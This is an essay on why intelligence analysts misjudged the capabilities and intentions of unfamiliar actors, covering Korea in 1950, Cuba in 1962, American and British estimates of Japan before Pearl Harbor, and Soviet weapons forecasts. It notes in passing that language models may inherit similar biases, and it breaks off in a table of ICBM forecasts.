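# Underestimation of Unfamiliar Actors' Capabilities by Intelligence Analysts and AI Models

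## What it means to underestimate an unfamiliar actor

Intelligence analysts judge, from incomplete evidence, what other states and armed groups can do and plan to do. Governments use these judgments to decide where to put troops, which weapons to buy and when to raise an alarm. Analysts have sometimes judged an opponent unable or unwilling to do something it then did, and writers on intelligence often blame the analysts' beliefs about the opponent more than a shortage of reports. People can now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same kind of question, and the models may make the same mistake.

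A low estimate of an actor's capabilities can be correct, since many actors are weak. Deciding whether a low estimate is an error of judgment or a reasonable guess requires some distinctions that people usually overlook when they talk about "underestimating the enemy."

Capability is what an actor can do with its people, equipment, training and organisation. Intention is what it plans or wants to do. An army may be able to take a city but not want to, or may want to take it but lack the trucks to do it. An unfamiliar actor is a state, group or other agent that the assessor has little direct experience of and few good records on, so judgments of its capability and intention rely on guesswork more than usual.

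For anything countable, the signed error is the estimate minus the true value, so underestimates are negative and overestimates are positive. On 25 November 1950, during the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo estimated that there were 70,000 Chinese troops in Korea. *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (Cohen, 1988) gives the true figure as about 300,000, which makes the signed error −230,000. Five days later the headquarters had raised its estimate to nearly 210,000, which was still about 90,000 too low. The sign matters because opposite errors cancel in an average. An office that is 50,000 too low half the time and 50,000 too high the other half is inaccurate, but it has no overall tendency to underestimate or overestimate.

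Forecasts of whether something will happen can be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an analyst gives each of many events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them should happen. A single event is little evidence of bad calibration, because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence at hand. Bayes' rule determines how much the evidence should change that probability, and when the evidence is weak, the result stays close to the prior.

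A negative signed error shows only that the estimate was too low. It points to an error of judgment if the evidence available at the time supported a higher estimate, and to a capability discount if the assessor went below the evidence because of who the actor was. This last condition is hard to apply because who an actor is can itself be evidence. For example, an army's performance in its last war should inform estimates of how it will perform in the next. An assessor applies a discount by marking the actor down further than its record warrants, or by continuing to mark it down after better evidence has come in. A discounted estimate can still turn out right if the actor fails for some other reason, and then nobody is likely to look for the discount.

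### Four sources of a low estimate

The best-known explanation is mirror-imaging, the assumption that another actor reasons, values and acts as the assessor would in its place. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book of articles written for CIA analysts, described how analysts who do not know how the other side thinks fill the gap with what the United States would do. In 1977, for instance, American agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about South Africa, tended to dismiss it because they thought Pretoria had no enemy it could use a bomb against. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after analysts had assumed that fear of American sanctions would deter its new government. Heuer accepted that mirror-imaging may be the only method left when an analyst has no insight into the other country's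 thinking, but he thought it never deserved much confidence.

Both of Heuer's examples of mirror-imaging concern what a government wanted, so extending the idea to capability needs separate evidence. Applied to capability, mirror-imaging is the inference "we could not do it that way, so they cannot". For example, a staff whose own army relies on trucks and radios may conclude that an army short of both cannot mount a large attack.

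The phrase "mirror image" also has an older sense. According to *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used it in 1961 to mean that the Soviets and Americans held much the same distorted picture of each other. Two governments that each call the other expansionist are mirror images in this sense, even if neither assumes that the other thinks as it does.

An assessor who relies on a stereotype judges the actor by beliefs about its nation, race, religion or class, and may be quite sure that the group's members are nothing like the assessor. Missing information can produce a low estimate even when the assessor has no prejudice, because people count what they can see. Wishful thinking produces a low estimate because the assessor wants it to be true.

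Any of these sources of error can produce the same low estimate in a single case, but they should respond differently as conditions change. More and better reports should shrink an error that comes from missing information, but may do little against a stereotype if the assessor interprets every new report in light of it. Wishful thinking should follow the assessor's interests, so an office would underrate an enemy it has promised to defeat quickly and perhaps overrate one that justifies its budget. Mirror-imaging should cause the largest errors when the actor's methods differ most from the assessor's own.

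Mirror-imaging can also cause errors in either direction, because it pulls the estimate towards the assessor's picture of itself. The assessor underestimates an actor that does something better than it does, or by means it never considered, and overestimates an actor that does it worse. The most closely argued American example of giving a rival too much credit is an estimate that most people remember as a failure to see a threat.

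### Cuba, September 1962

Soviet arms shipments to Cuba rose steeply in the summer of 1962. In *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a formal CIA estimate dated 19 September, analysts concluded that Moscow was arming the island mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They recognized that medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles there would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they thought a submarine base was more likely. They judged that either would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date, because it would involve far more risk than Moscow had accepted before. On 14 October, American aircraft photographed missile sites in Cuba.

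The analysts doubted that the Soviet Union would bring such missiles to Cuba, but they did not question that it had them or could bring them there. Their error was about Soviet intentions, so it doesn't show whether they underestimated Soviet capability.

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Sherman Kent (1964) defended the work of the Board of National Estimates, which he headed. He pointed first to the lack of evidence. Human observers had supplied more than a thousand items over six months, and the CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that could relate to the missiles. Kent thought that two or perhaps three of these should have "stopped the clock", but none had arrived by 19 September. Lacking direct evidence, the analysts turned to precedent. They reviewed how cautiously Soviet leaders had acted in earlier crises, considered how angry Americans were about Cuba, assumed that Moscow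 knew of this anger, and concluded that it would not run the risk. In the vocabulary above, they began with a low prior and had almost no evidence to change it.

Kent also rejected the obvious remedy of listing the worst things an adversary is capable of and predicting them all. An estimator who does this treats capability as if it were intention. Readers then either stop listening or become frightened and choose a bad policy. Kent wrote that the analysts had gone wrong because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

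Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, saw that sentence as the central problem. The analysts had modeled the Soviet leader as "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion, and Smith found no sign that anyone had tested the assumption. Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba and calculated that missiles, once operational, would prevent the United States from acting after it discovered them. The analysts had apparently not considered that possibility. If Smith is right, mirror-imaging led them to overestimate Khrushchev's caution and his understanding of American opinion. The Cuban case does not show mirror-imaging inflating an estimate of what an actor could do.

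The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts the estimate among the greatest blunders in the history of American estimating. Given the reports available at the time, it looks more like a defensible guess that turned out to be wrong. The untested assumption is harder to excuse, because so much of the conclusion depended on it and because the CIA's own director, John McCone, had been saying since August that the Soviets would take the risk.

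### Korea, autumn 1950

The failure to expect China's intervention in Korea is a more complicated case. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By October a United Nations force under MacArthur, mostly American and South Korean, had defeated the invasion and was advancing north towards the Chinese border. Chinese troops attacked in late October, broke off in early November, and attacked again on the night of 26 November with 30 divisions, although American charts showed 12. Over the next two months the UN forces retreated about 200 miles.

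Washington chiefly misjudged China's intentions. The CIA's *Critical Situations in the Far East*, dated 12 October 1950, assessed capabilities and intent separately. The analysts judged that Chinese ground forces could intervene "effectively, but not necessarily decisively", but that full-scale intervention was "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union had decided on a global war. By Cohen's account, the Chinese leadership had decided to intervene on 4 October, and large units began to cross the border within two days of the estimate. The judgment of capability held up rather well. China set out to destroy the UN forces and did them terrible harm, but by February 1951 its commander, Peng Dehuai, was telling Mao Zedong that no quick win was in sight. Before then, the Americans had begun to overestimate China's capabilities. On 29 December 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur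 that the Chinese appeared able to force the UN out of Korea.

MacArthur's intelligence staff in Tokyo were similarly optimistic, but for a different reason. They had studied how air power helped to break the North Korean army. An average North Korean division needed more than 200 tons of supplies a day to fight, and by early autumn it was getting as little as a tenth of that. The staff then compared the two armies' equipment. A North Korean division had 200 trucks that a Chinese division lacked, and 40 artillery pieces to the Chinese division's nine light howitzers. The staff reasoned that if bombing and hard fighting had beaten the better-equipped North Koreans, the same would beat the Chinese.

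Cohen accepts the figures but judges that Tokyo rated Chinese military effectiveness "far too low", which makes this, unlike Cuba, an underestimate of capability. The Chinese fought differently from the North Koreans. They infiltrated, attacked at night and at close range, and enveloped positions instead of assaulting them behind artillery. The shortages that lowered Tokyo's rating also helped make them hard to find, since they had no radios below the regiment and so gave American listeners little to intercept. Their discipline on the march and in camouflage hid over two thirds of the force.

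Writers disagree about its cause. Rose (2001), in *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*, largely blames stereotype, arguing that MacArthur was known to disregard the Chinese as soldiers and that his command took it on faith that no Asian troops could stand up to American power. That would be a capability discount in the strict sense. Patton (2002), in *A Personal Perspective*, who had worked on the subject in the early 1950s, called Rose's article unbalanced and an injustice to the analysts of the time. Some of Cohen's material is also hard to reconcile with Rose's explanation, since MacArthur told Washington in November that the Chinese "now make first-class soldiers". Corrado (2023), in *Biases blind us to the risk of Chinese military intervention in Korea*, names mirror-imaging among several biases, saying that Americans could not imagine that a poor country just out of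 a civil war would take on a nuclear power. That explains a mistake about China's willingness to fight, but does little to explain one about its capabilities, such as its trucks and howitzers.

Missing information contributed to the underestimate, partly because the Chinese deliberately hid their strength. They used former Nationalist soldiers in the first attack and saved their better troops for the second. Peng later wrote of deliberately appearing weak to make the enemy arrogant. When the first attack stopped, American commanders concluded that they had beaten it off. This may have been wishful thinking, or Peng's plan may have worked.

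Cohen's explanation, that the staff judged an unfamiliar army by the last one they had beaten, seems the best supported because he built it from Tokyo's daily summaries. It does not exactly match any of the usual four sources. Missing information can lead to that kind of substitution, and so might a belief that one Asian communist army is much like another. Nobody can tell from the summaries alone which of these was the cause.

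### The selection problem

Cuba and Korea are famous because the analysts were wrong. Cases chosen that way can show how an error came about, but not how often analysts err or in which direction. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews of a book on intelligence success and failure, the political scientist Robert Jervis writes that almost all studies of intelligence failure look only at failures, including those by scholars, himself among them, who teach their students not to do this.

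Suppose an agency makes 100 serious underestimates and 100 serious overestimates. Ten of the underestimates end in a surprise attack and a public inquiry. Most of the overestimates lead only to unneeded preparations, and one leads to an inquiry. Historians then have eleven inquiries to study, ten of them about underestimates, even though the agency made both errors equally often.

Secrecy adds to the problem. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, an early essay on the Cuban case, notes that scholars get very little material on intelligence work, and that the document that had reached them was a report on a failure. Successes are also hard to see. In *Constructing Cassandra*, Jones and Silberzahn set aside the CIA's presumed successes because a success becomes a "nonevent". In a foreword to Cooper's *Curing Analytic Pathologies* (2005), the former intelligence official Fritz Ermarth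 wrote that there was no adequate body of case studies covering both successes and failures. Those who review the failures are also biased. *Why Bad Things Happen* points out that people who know the outcome overrate how well they would have judged.

Kent gave some idea of the missing denominator. His office produced between 50 and 80 national estimates a year, and he maintained that they had been right in hundreds of cases. He had an interest in saying so, and only scored records of analysts' forecasts could test the claim. Even the famous failures were not all underestimates. In both of the failures that *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2011) examines, analysts credited a government with more than it had. They believed in 1978 that the Shah of Iran was secure, and they claimed in 2002 that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

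A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Some actors appear often in that text, while others appear seldom or mostly in their enemies' accounts. A model could learn from this to associate an actor's name with competence or failure. The text probably also includes histories of famous intelligence failures, so a model may absorb the historians' selection of cases along with the facts.

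## American and British estimates of Japan before December 1941

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from Japanese carriers attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, killing more than 2,400 Americans. Japanese forces struck British Malaya and the American-held Philippines at almost the same time. In February 1942 they took Singapore, Britain's main naval base in the region. Historians long blamed these defeats on contempt for the Japanese. That explanation is easier to test for Japan than for Korea, because American officers had reported on Japan's forces for twenty years before the war and their reports survive.

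### What observers saw in China

Northridge later argued in *Pearl Harbor*, an article in the CIA's journal, that the United States failed to foresee the attack largely because Americans had a false picture of Japan. He had lived in China for several years, one of them under Japanese military rule.

Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. Military attachés, officers posted to embassies to report on foreign forces, could watch large battles from cities where they had legal protection. Missionaries and businessmen told them about the countryside. By Northridge's account, the attachés admired how Japanese generals recovered from near-disaster around Shanghai and moved large bodies of troops through country with hardly any transport. They also noted the infantry's training and endurance, the artillery's accuracy and the power of the army's aircraft. The navy was harder to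 judge because it fought no fleet battles. But Japan built and ran a merchant fleet as good as any, and Northridge thought it imprudent to assume that its warships were worse than its army.

Most Americans thought that the Japanese could imitate but not invent. In one popular story, Japanese shipbuilders stole British plans for a warship, but the British had swapped in faulty ones, and the finished ships rolled over and sank at launch. Americans also thought that Japanese industry could make only shoddy goods, judging it by its cheap light bulbs rather than by its hydroelectric systems. They believed that Japanese eyesight and nerves were too poor for flying or bombing.

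The estimates also covered Japan's intentions. People said that Japan could not seriously harm the United States and knew it, and that such a cultivated nation would never try anyway. The Japanese government encouraged the second belief by sending beautifully printed art books to American schools, and a semi-official tourist bureau sold summer tours of Japan at very low fares.

Northridge contrasted evidence with belief, but he did not show that intelligence officers had the evidence. He wrote that observers "presumably reported" what they saw in China, without citing any reports. The officers discounted Japan only if they received good evidence and ignored it, and they may never have received it.

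### How a stereotype gets past an analyst who rejects it

Northridge's most useful idea is that the stereotype can mislead even an analyst who rejects some or all of it. Most of his material comes from other people, so when he accepts an expert's opinion, he may be accepting a conclusion that rests on a belief he has rejected.

Suppose an analyst rejects the story that the Japanese have poor eyesight, and he asks an aviation specialist how accurately Japanese crews can bomb a ship. The specialist believes the story and answers "not very". Because the analyst hears the answer without the reasoning, he cannot correct for the story's influence on it. If a second specialist believes the same story, the analyst will probably mistake their agreement for confirmation.

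*'Never Thought They Could Pull Off Such an Attack'* (Nafrada and Caddell, 2021) gives examples of how such beliefs spread. In March 1941 a popular aviation magazine said that Japan was secretive about its aircraft because the Japanese knew they lacked originality and were embarrassed by it, and in June the U.S. Naval Institute reprinted this in *Proceedings*, a journal for naval officers. Admiral Wilson Brown, who commanded cruisers in the Pacific Fleet, was sure that the Japanese were naturally poor pilots. His evidence was that a Singer Sewing Machine Company executive had told him the firm kept its employees off Japanese airlines. Fletcher Pratt, a popular military writer, asserted in 1939 that the Japanese had defective inner ears and therefore poor balance, and several military journals reviewed his book favourably.

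So the beliefs did reach naval officers. Whether they reached the official estimates is a separate matter, and settling it means reading the estimates.

### The attachés' reports

*Blinded by the Rising Sun* (Pyke, 2016) examines American reports on Japanese air and naval power from 1920 to 1941. In the 1920s Japan was remarkably open. The naval attaché in Tokyo wrote to the Navy Ministry with questions about its air service and got full replies. When he asked how many reserve airmen it had, the ministry replied that this was "difficult to express" in figures, but when he requested a meeting, a Japanese officer explained that there were none. Americans also toured the aircraft factories and talked freely with the designers. They correctly reported that Japan depended on foreign aircraft and lagged well behind the West.

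After 1937 Japan closed its bases and factories to attachés. They had to rely on newspapers, aviation magazines and chance sightings, and their reports on aircraft and tactics became vague and often wrong. Pyke reasons that if racism had been the decisive cause, the reports of 1922 should have been as bad as those of 1938. He concludes that secrecy was the main cause, and that officers turned to national stereotypes and mirror-imaging when they lacked better information.

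The comparison is good, but it proves less than Pyke wants. In the 1920s Japan's air services did copy foreign designs, so an officer convinced that the Japanese could only copy would have written accurate reports even if he observed little. That belief stopped being true in the mid-1930s, at about the time observers were losing access, and either change could have made later reports inaccurate.

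Even when Americans had good information about Japanese aircraft, they often misread or discounted it. In 1938 the Chinese tested a Japanese A5M fighter that they had shot down, and the Americans who reported on it concluded that Japan could now build aircraft without foreign supplies. Pyke found no other report that drew this wider conclusion from an aircraft's details. The G3M bomber was also a Japanese design, but Americans at first called it a copy of a German Junkers. In 1939 three naval officers inspected one for an hour, praised its construction and took it for a copy of a Heinkel. A year later the naval attaché wrongly reported that the new Zero fighter had two engines, one pulling and one pushing, and traced it to a Fokker design. In January 1941 an assistant attaché sat in the cockpit of a real Zero at an exhibition and sent home good figures on it, but the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics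 discounted them.

Secrecy does not explain why officers assumed that every new Japanese aircraft was a copy. Their reports come close to showing a capability discount in the strict sense, since the officers kept underrating Japan after better evidence had come in. It is less clear whether they did so because of race. The observation that Japan copied foreign designs had been accurate for more than ten years, and hundreds of reports had repeated it, so some officers may simply have kept an old belief too long. Others were plainly influenced by more than Japan's record, including one who wrote in July 1937 that a "natural inaptitude" for aviation would keep Japan behind "more progressive occidental countries".

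Unlike Heuer's cases, the Zero is an example of mirror-imaging about capability. Japan had trouble making powerful engines, so the designer, Horikoshi Jiro, saved weight by leaving out the pilot's armour and self-sealing fuel tanks. This gave the fighter very long range and great agility on a modest engine. American engineers would not have made that trade and could not understand why anyone would build such a light aircraft.

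They reasoned the same way about torpedoes. Pearl Harbor is about 45 feet deep, too shallow for the torpedoes that American aircraft dropped, and Nafrada and Caddell write that the engineers assumed Japanese torpedoes would do no better. The ships had no torpedo nets. Japan had modified its torpedoes to run in shallow water, but only at the last minute, as Dower and Hein (2010) point out in *The Failure of Imagination*. An estimate made a year earlier could have been correct about the torpedoes Japan then had.

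Pyke's findings on the Japanese navy mostly fit the expectation that mirror-imaging does most harm where methods differ. American officers judged Japanese battleships fairly well, apart from the giant Yamato class, because the two navies used battleships in similar ways. They badly misjudged Japan's night fighting and torpedoes, where its practice was different. Aircraft carriers are an exception, because the Americans assumed that Japan was far worse than they were at using them, rather than projecting their own abilities onto it.

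### British estimates

Air Chief Marshal Sir Robert Brooke-Popham, the British commander-in-chief in the Far East, once looked at Japanese troops across the frontier from Hong Kong and dismissed the idea that they could make an "intelligent fighting force". The historian Alvin Coox wrote that Westerners underrated Japanese soldiers because of the soldiers' slovenly appearance, racism, Japan's secrecy, and a shortage of attachés and of officers who had learned Japanese. Pyke gives an American example of the staffing problem. The U.S. Army never sent an air specialist to the U.S. embassy in Tokyo, so an infantry or artillery officer had to monitor Japan's two air services.

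Brooke-Popham later gave a much fuller account of the errors in *Operations in the Far East* (1948), the despatch he had submitted to the Chiefs of Staff in May 1942. In its section on intelligence, reproduced in FEPOW Family's *Special Features of the Operations*, he called the misreading of the Japanese government's intention perhaps the most serious mistake. Until the end of November 1941, his headquarters did not believe that Japan might be on the verge of war. The British had estimated the size of the force that would attack Malaya fairly accurately, but they had underrated how well it would fight. Japanese troops could land on beaches in bad weather, and they repaired bridges and airfields quickly. They carried less artillery than the British, ate simple food and needed fewer vehicles, which made them less dependent on roads. The British seem to have mistaken this light equipment for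 weakness, as MacArthur's staff later did with the Chinese. As a defeated commander, Brooke-Popham had some reason to praise his enemy, but he included his own headquarters among those at fault.

The evidence on the Royal Navy is more disputed. The historian Arthur Marder argued that the navy rated the Japanese fleet as only about as efficient as the Italian one, and he blamed ignorance and racial prejudice. Other writers also blame wishful thinking. In this view, as described by the military history website Weapons and Warfare, Britain was running short of ships to match Japan's in the late 1930s, so the navy looked for evidence that Japan could not use its fleet well. It put Japanese efficiency at 80 per cent of its own.

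The 80 per cent figure may partly have allowed for ships in dock, rather than reflecting a low opinion of the Japanese navy, because Japanese warships spent long periods out of service for remedial work. Admiral Sir William Davis, who served on the naval staff in 1941, recalled that many of his colleagues rejected the figure. According to Weapons and Warfare, he said that they knew little about Japanese efficiency and "thought it best to over-estimate rather than underestimate". He said this after the war, when few officers would have wanted to admit to the lower estimate. Nobody has a true value of Japanese efficiency to compare with the 80 per cent, so nobody knows whether the figure was too high or too low, or by how much.

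John Ferris did much to move historians away from race as the main explanation. His article "Worthy of Some Better Enemy?" (1993) examined British estimates of the Japanese army from 1919 to 1941. According to Pyke's summary, Ferris accepts that racism was present but treats it as one factor among many, and stresses that countries, and services within a country, interpreted the evidence differently. He also finds that many estimates of the Japanese army were strikingly accurate, but that estimates of the branches that relied on advanced technology were too low. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises a later essay by Ferris as showing that the British increasingly missed Japan's advances in air power during the 1930s. Pyke wrote his thesis under Ferris, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

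Racial contempt could have lowered estimates of Japan's air services without lowering those of its army, because the stereotype that Northridge described was mostly about machines. Someone who thought that the Japanese could march and fight but could not invent, manufacture or fly would have rated the army fairly and the air services too low. Differences in access would have had the same effect, because foreigners could watch infantry in China but could seldom get near a new aircraft. The two causes probably worked together. Ford, another historian of the British estimates, writes that secrecy and the lack of any earlier fighting against Japan worsened contempt for Japanese military skill.

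### Signals, noise and Admiral Kimmel's remark

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter gave an explanation that depends less on a low opinion of Japan. American intelligence had many signals of the coming attack, but they were mixed in with a mass of irrelevant ones, which she called noise. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes one signal from January 1941, when the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, passed on a report from the Peruvian minister that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if relations broke down. The United States had no good way to check it. By December, American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages but had large gaps in its naval codes, and the attacking fleet kept radio silence. Days before the attack, analysts in Hawaii told Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the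 Pacific Fleet, that they did not know where four Japanese carriers were.

Northridge replied in a footnote that the stereotype he described was a particular kind of noise. This seems to understate his idea, because a stereotype affects which reports people treat as noise. An officer who thinks that Japan cannot reach Hawaii will dismiss the Peruvian minister's story as gossip. Wohlstetter allowed for this when she wrote that people attend to the signals that "support current expectations about enemy behavior". Her account explains well why nobody predicted the place and the day, but it is less helpful for the Zero, because the Navy had good figures on the plane and did not believe them.

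The most quoted evidence that contempt weakened Hawaii's defences is a remark by Kimmel. During the congressional hearings of 1945–46, Edward Morgan, the lawyer who later drafted the majority report, asked him over a lunch break why he had left the fleet in harbour after Washington's war warning of 27 November. According to Morgan, Kimmel answered with a racist insult and said he never thought that the Japanese "could pull off such an attack, so far from Japan". Dower and Hein note that this is Morgan's recollection from years later, and the transcript of the hearings contains nothing like it. Nafrada and Caddell took their title from the remark without mentioning that it comes from Morgan's recollection.

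If Kimmel said it, he probably meant it, because his official defence was that Washington had withheld information from him. According to an official U.S. Navy history, Kimmel and his predecessor were well aware that aircraft could attack Pearl Harbor. The U.S. Navy had itself surprised the base with carriers in exercises between the wars. Kimmel could have known all this and still doubted that Japan's carriers were capable of such an attack.

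### Capability, intention and the choice of target

Pyke attributes the early defeats mainly to the failure to discover what Japan's leaders intended and where and when they would strike. He argues that even 40 minutes' warning would have greatly reduced the damage at Pearl Harbor, while perfect knowledge of Japanese aircraft would have done little for an unprepared fleet at anchor. Underrating the quality of Japan's forces did harm in particular fights, such as American pilots' first encounters with the Zero, and contributed to defeats in night battles off Guadalcanal in late 1942. Brooke-Popham also considered Japan's intentions more important than its capabilities. This ranking seems right for Pearl Harbor itself.

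An accurate estimate of Japan's capabilities helped lead many Americans to misjudge its intentions. American analysts knew that Japan lacked the oil, steel and machine tools for a long war, and many Americans concluded that it would not start a war it could not win. Japan's leaders thought that waiting would be worse. Prime Minister Tojo told a meeting in November 1941 that Japan would become a "third-class nation after two or three years" if it sat still.

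Underestimating Japan's capabilities also made Hawaii look like an unlikely target. The British thought that Japan might attack the Philippines, Malaya or the Dutch East Indies in force, but not the Philippines and Malaya at once, let alone Pearl Harbor as well. On 5 December the U.S. Army's intelligence staff predicted that for the next four months Germany would remain the only power able to launch large strategic offensives. An officer who believed that Japan could manage only one big operation had good reason to expect it in Southeast Asia rather than Hawaii. American estimates of Japan's strategic and industrial position, which Pyke calls consistently excellent, were excellent for a long war but too low for the months that mattered in 1941. Dower and Hein report that Japan was building more than twice as many military aircraft a month as the Americans thought.

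Nafrada and Caddell give prejudice a larger part than Pyke does. They accept that nobody could have given specific warning days or weeks ahead, and that poor access and Japanese security hid the strike as much as anything did, but they criticise the defences. Kimmel and General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, worried about sabotage by Japanese Americans, though there were no saboteurs. Because of this worry, the Army parked its aircraft wingtip to wingtip, which made them easier to guard but also easy to destroy with bombs. If Nafrada and Caddell are right, the prejudice that led the commanders to underestimate Japan's navy also made them overestimate the danger from Japanese Americans.

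Nafrada and Caddell attribute the failure to ethnocentric groupthink, meaning that a small group of similar men shared beliefs about the Japanese that nobody around them challenged, and they recommend a more diverse workforce. Their evidence better supports a narrower recommendation, which is to employ experts and put them where commanders will listen to them. The officers they credit with understanding Japan, Arthur McCollum, Edwin Layton and Joseph Rochefort, were white men who had lived there and knew the language. It is reasonable to guess that a more diverse staff would have defended Hawaii better, but one case cannot settle the question. In the later *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, Nafrada and Caddell (2024) again stressed that too few people who understood Japan had held key posts in 1941. They warned that Americans may now misunderstand China, and that preparations for that rivalry could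 rely too much on people who think alike.

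## American estimates of Soviet weapons, 1948 to 1976

The Soviet record is better evidence than a single disaster like Pearl Harbor of whether analysts tend to err in one direction, because from 1946 American agencies forecast Soviet weapons repeatedly, in quiet years as well as alarming ones, and usually gave a number and a date. From the 1950s the main forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which gave the agencies' common view and printed dissents in footnotes. The CIA began to declassify these in bulk in the 1990s, and in November 1994 it released 80 on Soviet strategic forces, mostly long-range nuclear weapons, according to the CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities*. Historians can now compare the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

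### The first atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury (2005) traces the CIA's forecasts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one, and they repeated this estimate five days before the test. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, notes that they gave the same estimate on 20 September, more than two weeks after an American aircraft had picked up radioactive traces of the explosion.

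The most probable date was nearly four years too late. (A date that is too late underestimates the actor, as does a count of troops or missiles that is too low.) Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the agency had made an "error of a few months". That is roughly true counting from mid-1950, but analysts had called that date only remotely possible. Forecasters often miss the most likely date, but an event that comes before the earliest date they allowed is much better evidence that they were overconfident.

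The analysts had based their estimate mainly on the supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and the Americans and British had bought up supplies elsewhere. The analysts took their timetable from the American wartime programme and made no allowance for Soviet spies, captured German scientists or the knowledge that a bomb would work. Better evidence began to arrive in December 1946, when a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported large shipments of distilled calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal. The plant was soon sending 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Each month's shipment was enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts kept their old figure for Soviet ore and concluded that a programme of that size was impossible.

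General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, which was less accurate than the CIA's estimate. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how Groves consulted American industrialists in 1945. A DuPont official, recalling an ammonia plant that the firm had built in Moscow, said that Soviet mechanics let machinery "pound itself to death". Houghton calls Groves's mistake mirror-imaging, because he assumed that the Soviets would have to build a bomb the American way. The official's remark sounds more like a low opinion of Soviet workers, though he had some experience to base it on.

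Contempt is harder to find in the CIA's error. Its analysts trusted a geological survey over a secret source, and they might have done the same with any country. In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on Houghton's later book, Timothy McDonnell accepts that Americans thought Soviet science was backward but puts more weight on their lack of access. The Americans became sure that Germany was not building a bomb only after they invaded and questioned its scientists, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Lack of access explains why the CIA knew so little, but it does not explain why the analysts discounted Bitterfeld.

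Within a year, American estimates were too high instead of too low. In an August 1950 memorandum, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs it could use against the United States. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the fullest account of these forecasts, the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons at the time.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

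From 1955 to 1957, analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could reach the United States. The forecast caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 equipped as tankers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes and studies of Soviet aircraft factories helped the CIA correct the error by 1958.

Over much the same period, analysts expected the force of medium bombers, which threatened Europe and Asia, to level off at about 700. By 1960 there were more than 1,400. This forecast was more than 700 too low, and the one for the other type of bomber was about 600 too high. The two forecasts would look almost perfect if scored together, because they add up to 1,400 or 1,500 bombers and the Soviet Union had a little over 1,550.

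Until early 1957, American analysts expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. That December, analysts changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and forecast up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961. In February 1960 they cut that forecast to between 140 and 200, but the Soviet Union had only four in 1961. Analysts also forecast that medium- and intermediate-range missiles would level off at 250 launchers, but the Soviet Union built 709.

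American analysts knew they had little evidence about Soviet missiles. In February 1961, Sherman Kent of the Board of National Estimates drafted a briefing admitting that the evidence on missile numbers was so poor that he would have preferred to give no figures. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes the draft, along with a talking paper that explains how the estimates became so large. American collectors could not watch most of the Soviet Union, so analysts decided that missile sites could exist even where they had no firm evidence of them. This reasoning is sound for one unsearched area, but it also meant that finding nothing could never lower the estimate. According to a Defense Department history, an interagency group concluded in April 1960 that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site, but the official estimate for that summer was 35 missiles on launchers.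 Analysts did not abandon the high forecasts until satellite photographs came in during 1961, and that September they estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers.

Some of the overestimation was deliberate. Garthoff writes that analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought underestimating the threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only waste money. If so, the published numbers were higher than what the analysts believed, and part of the positive signed error reflects caution. Admiral Davis defended the Royal Navy's figures for Japan on the same grounds.

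Garthoff blames mirror-imaging for the low estimates of Soviet medium-range forces, which caution does not explain. American planners worried about weapons that could cross an ocean, so they treated Soviet forces aimed at Europe and Asia as a side matter. But Soviet planners had NATO's nuclear bases close to their borders. As late as October 1963, analysts admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for building such large medium-range forces.

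### The forecasts of the 1960s

Once they had satellites, American analysts could count launchers and see new ones under construction. Their forecasts for the next year or two were generally accurate from 1963, but their longer-range forecasts were too low, often by more than half. The table compares some of these longer-range forecasts with the missile-gap forecasts, using Garthoff's figures.

| Forecast made | ICBM launchers forecast | Target date | Later count | Signed error |
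|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | mid-1961 | 4 | up to +496 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | mid-1961 | 4 | +136 to +196 |
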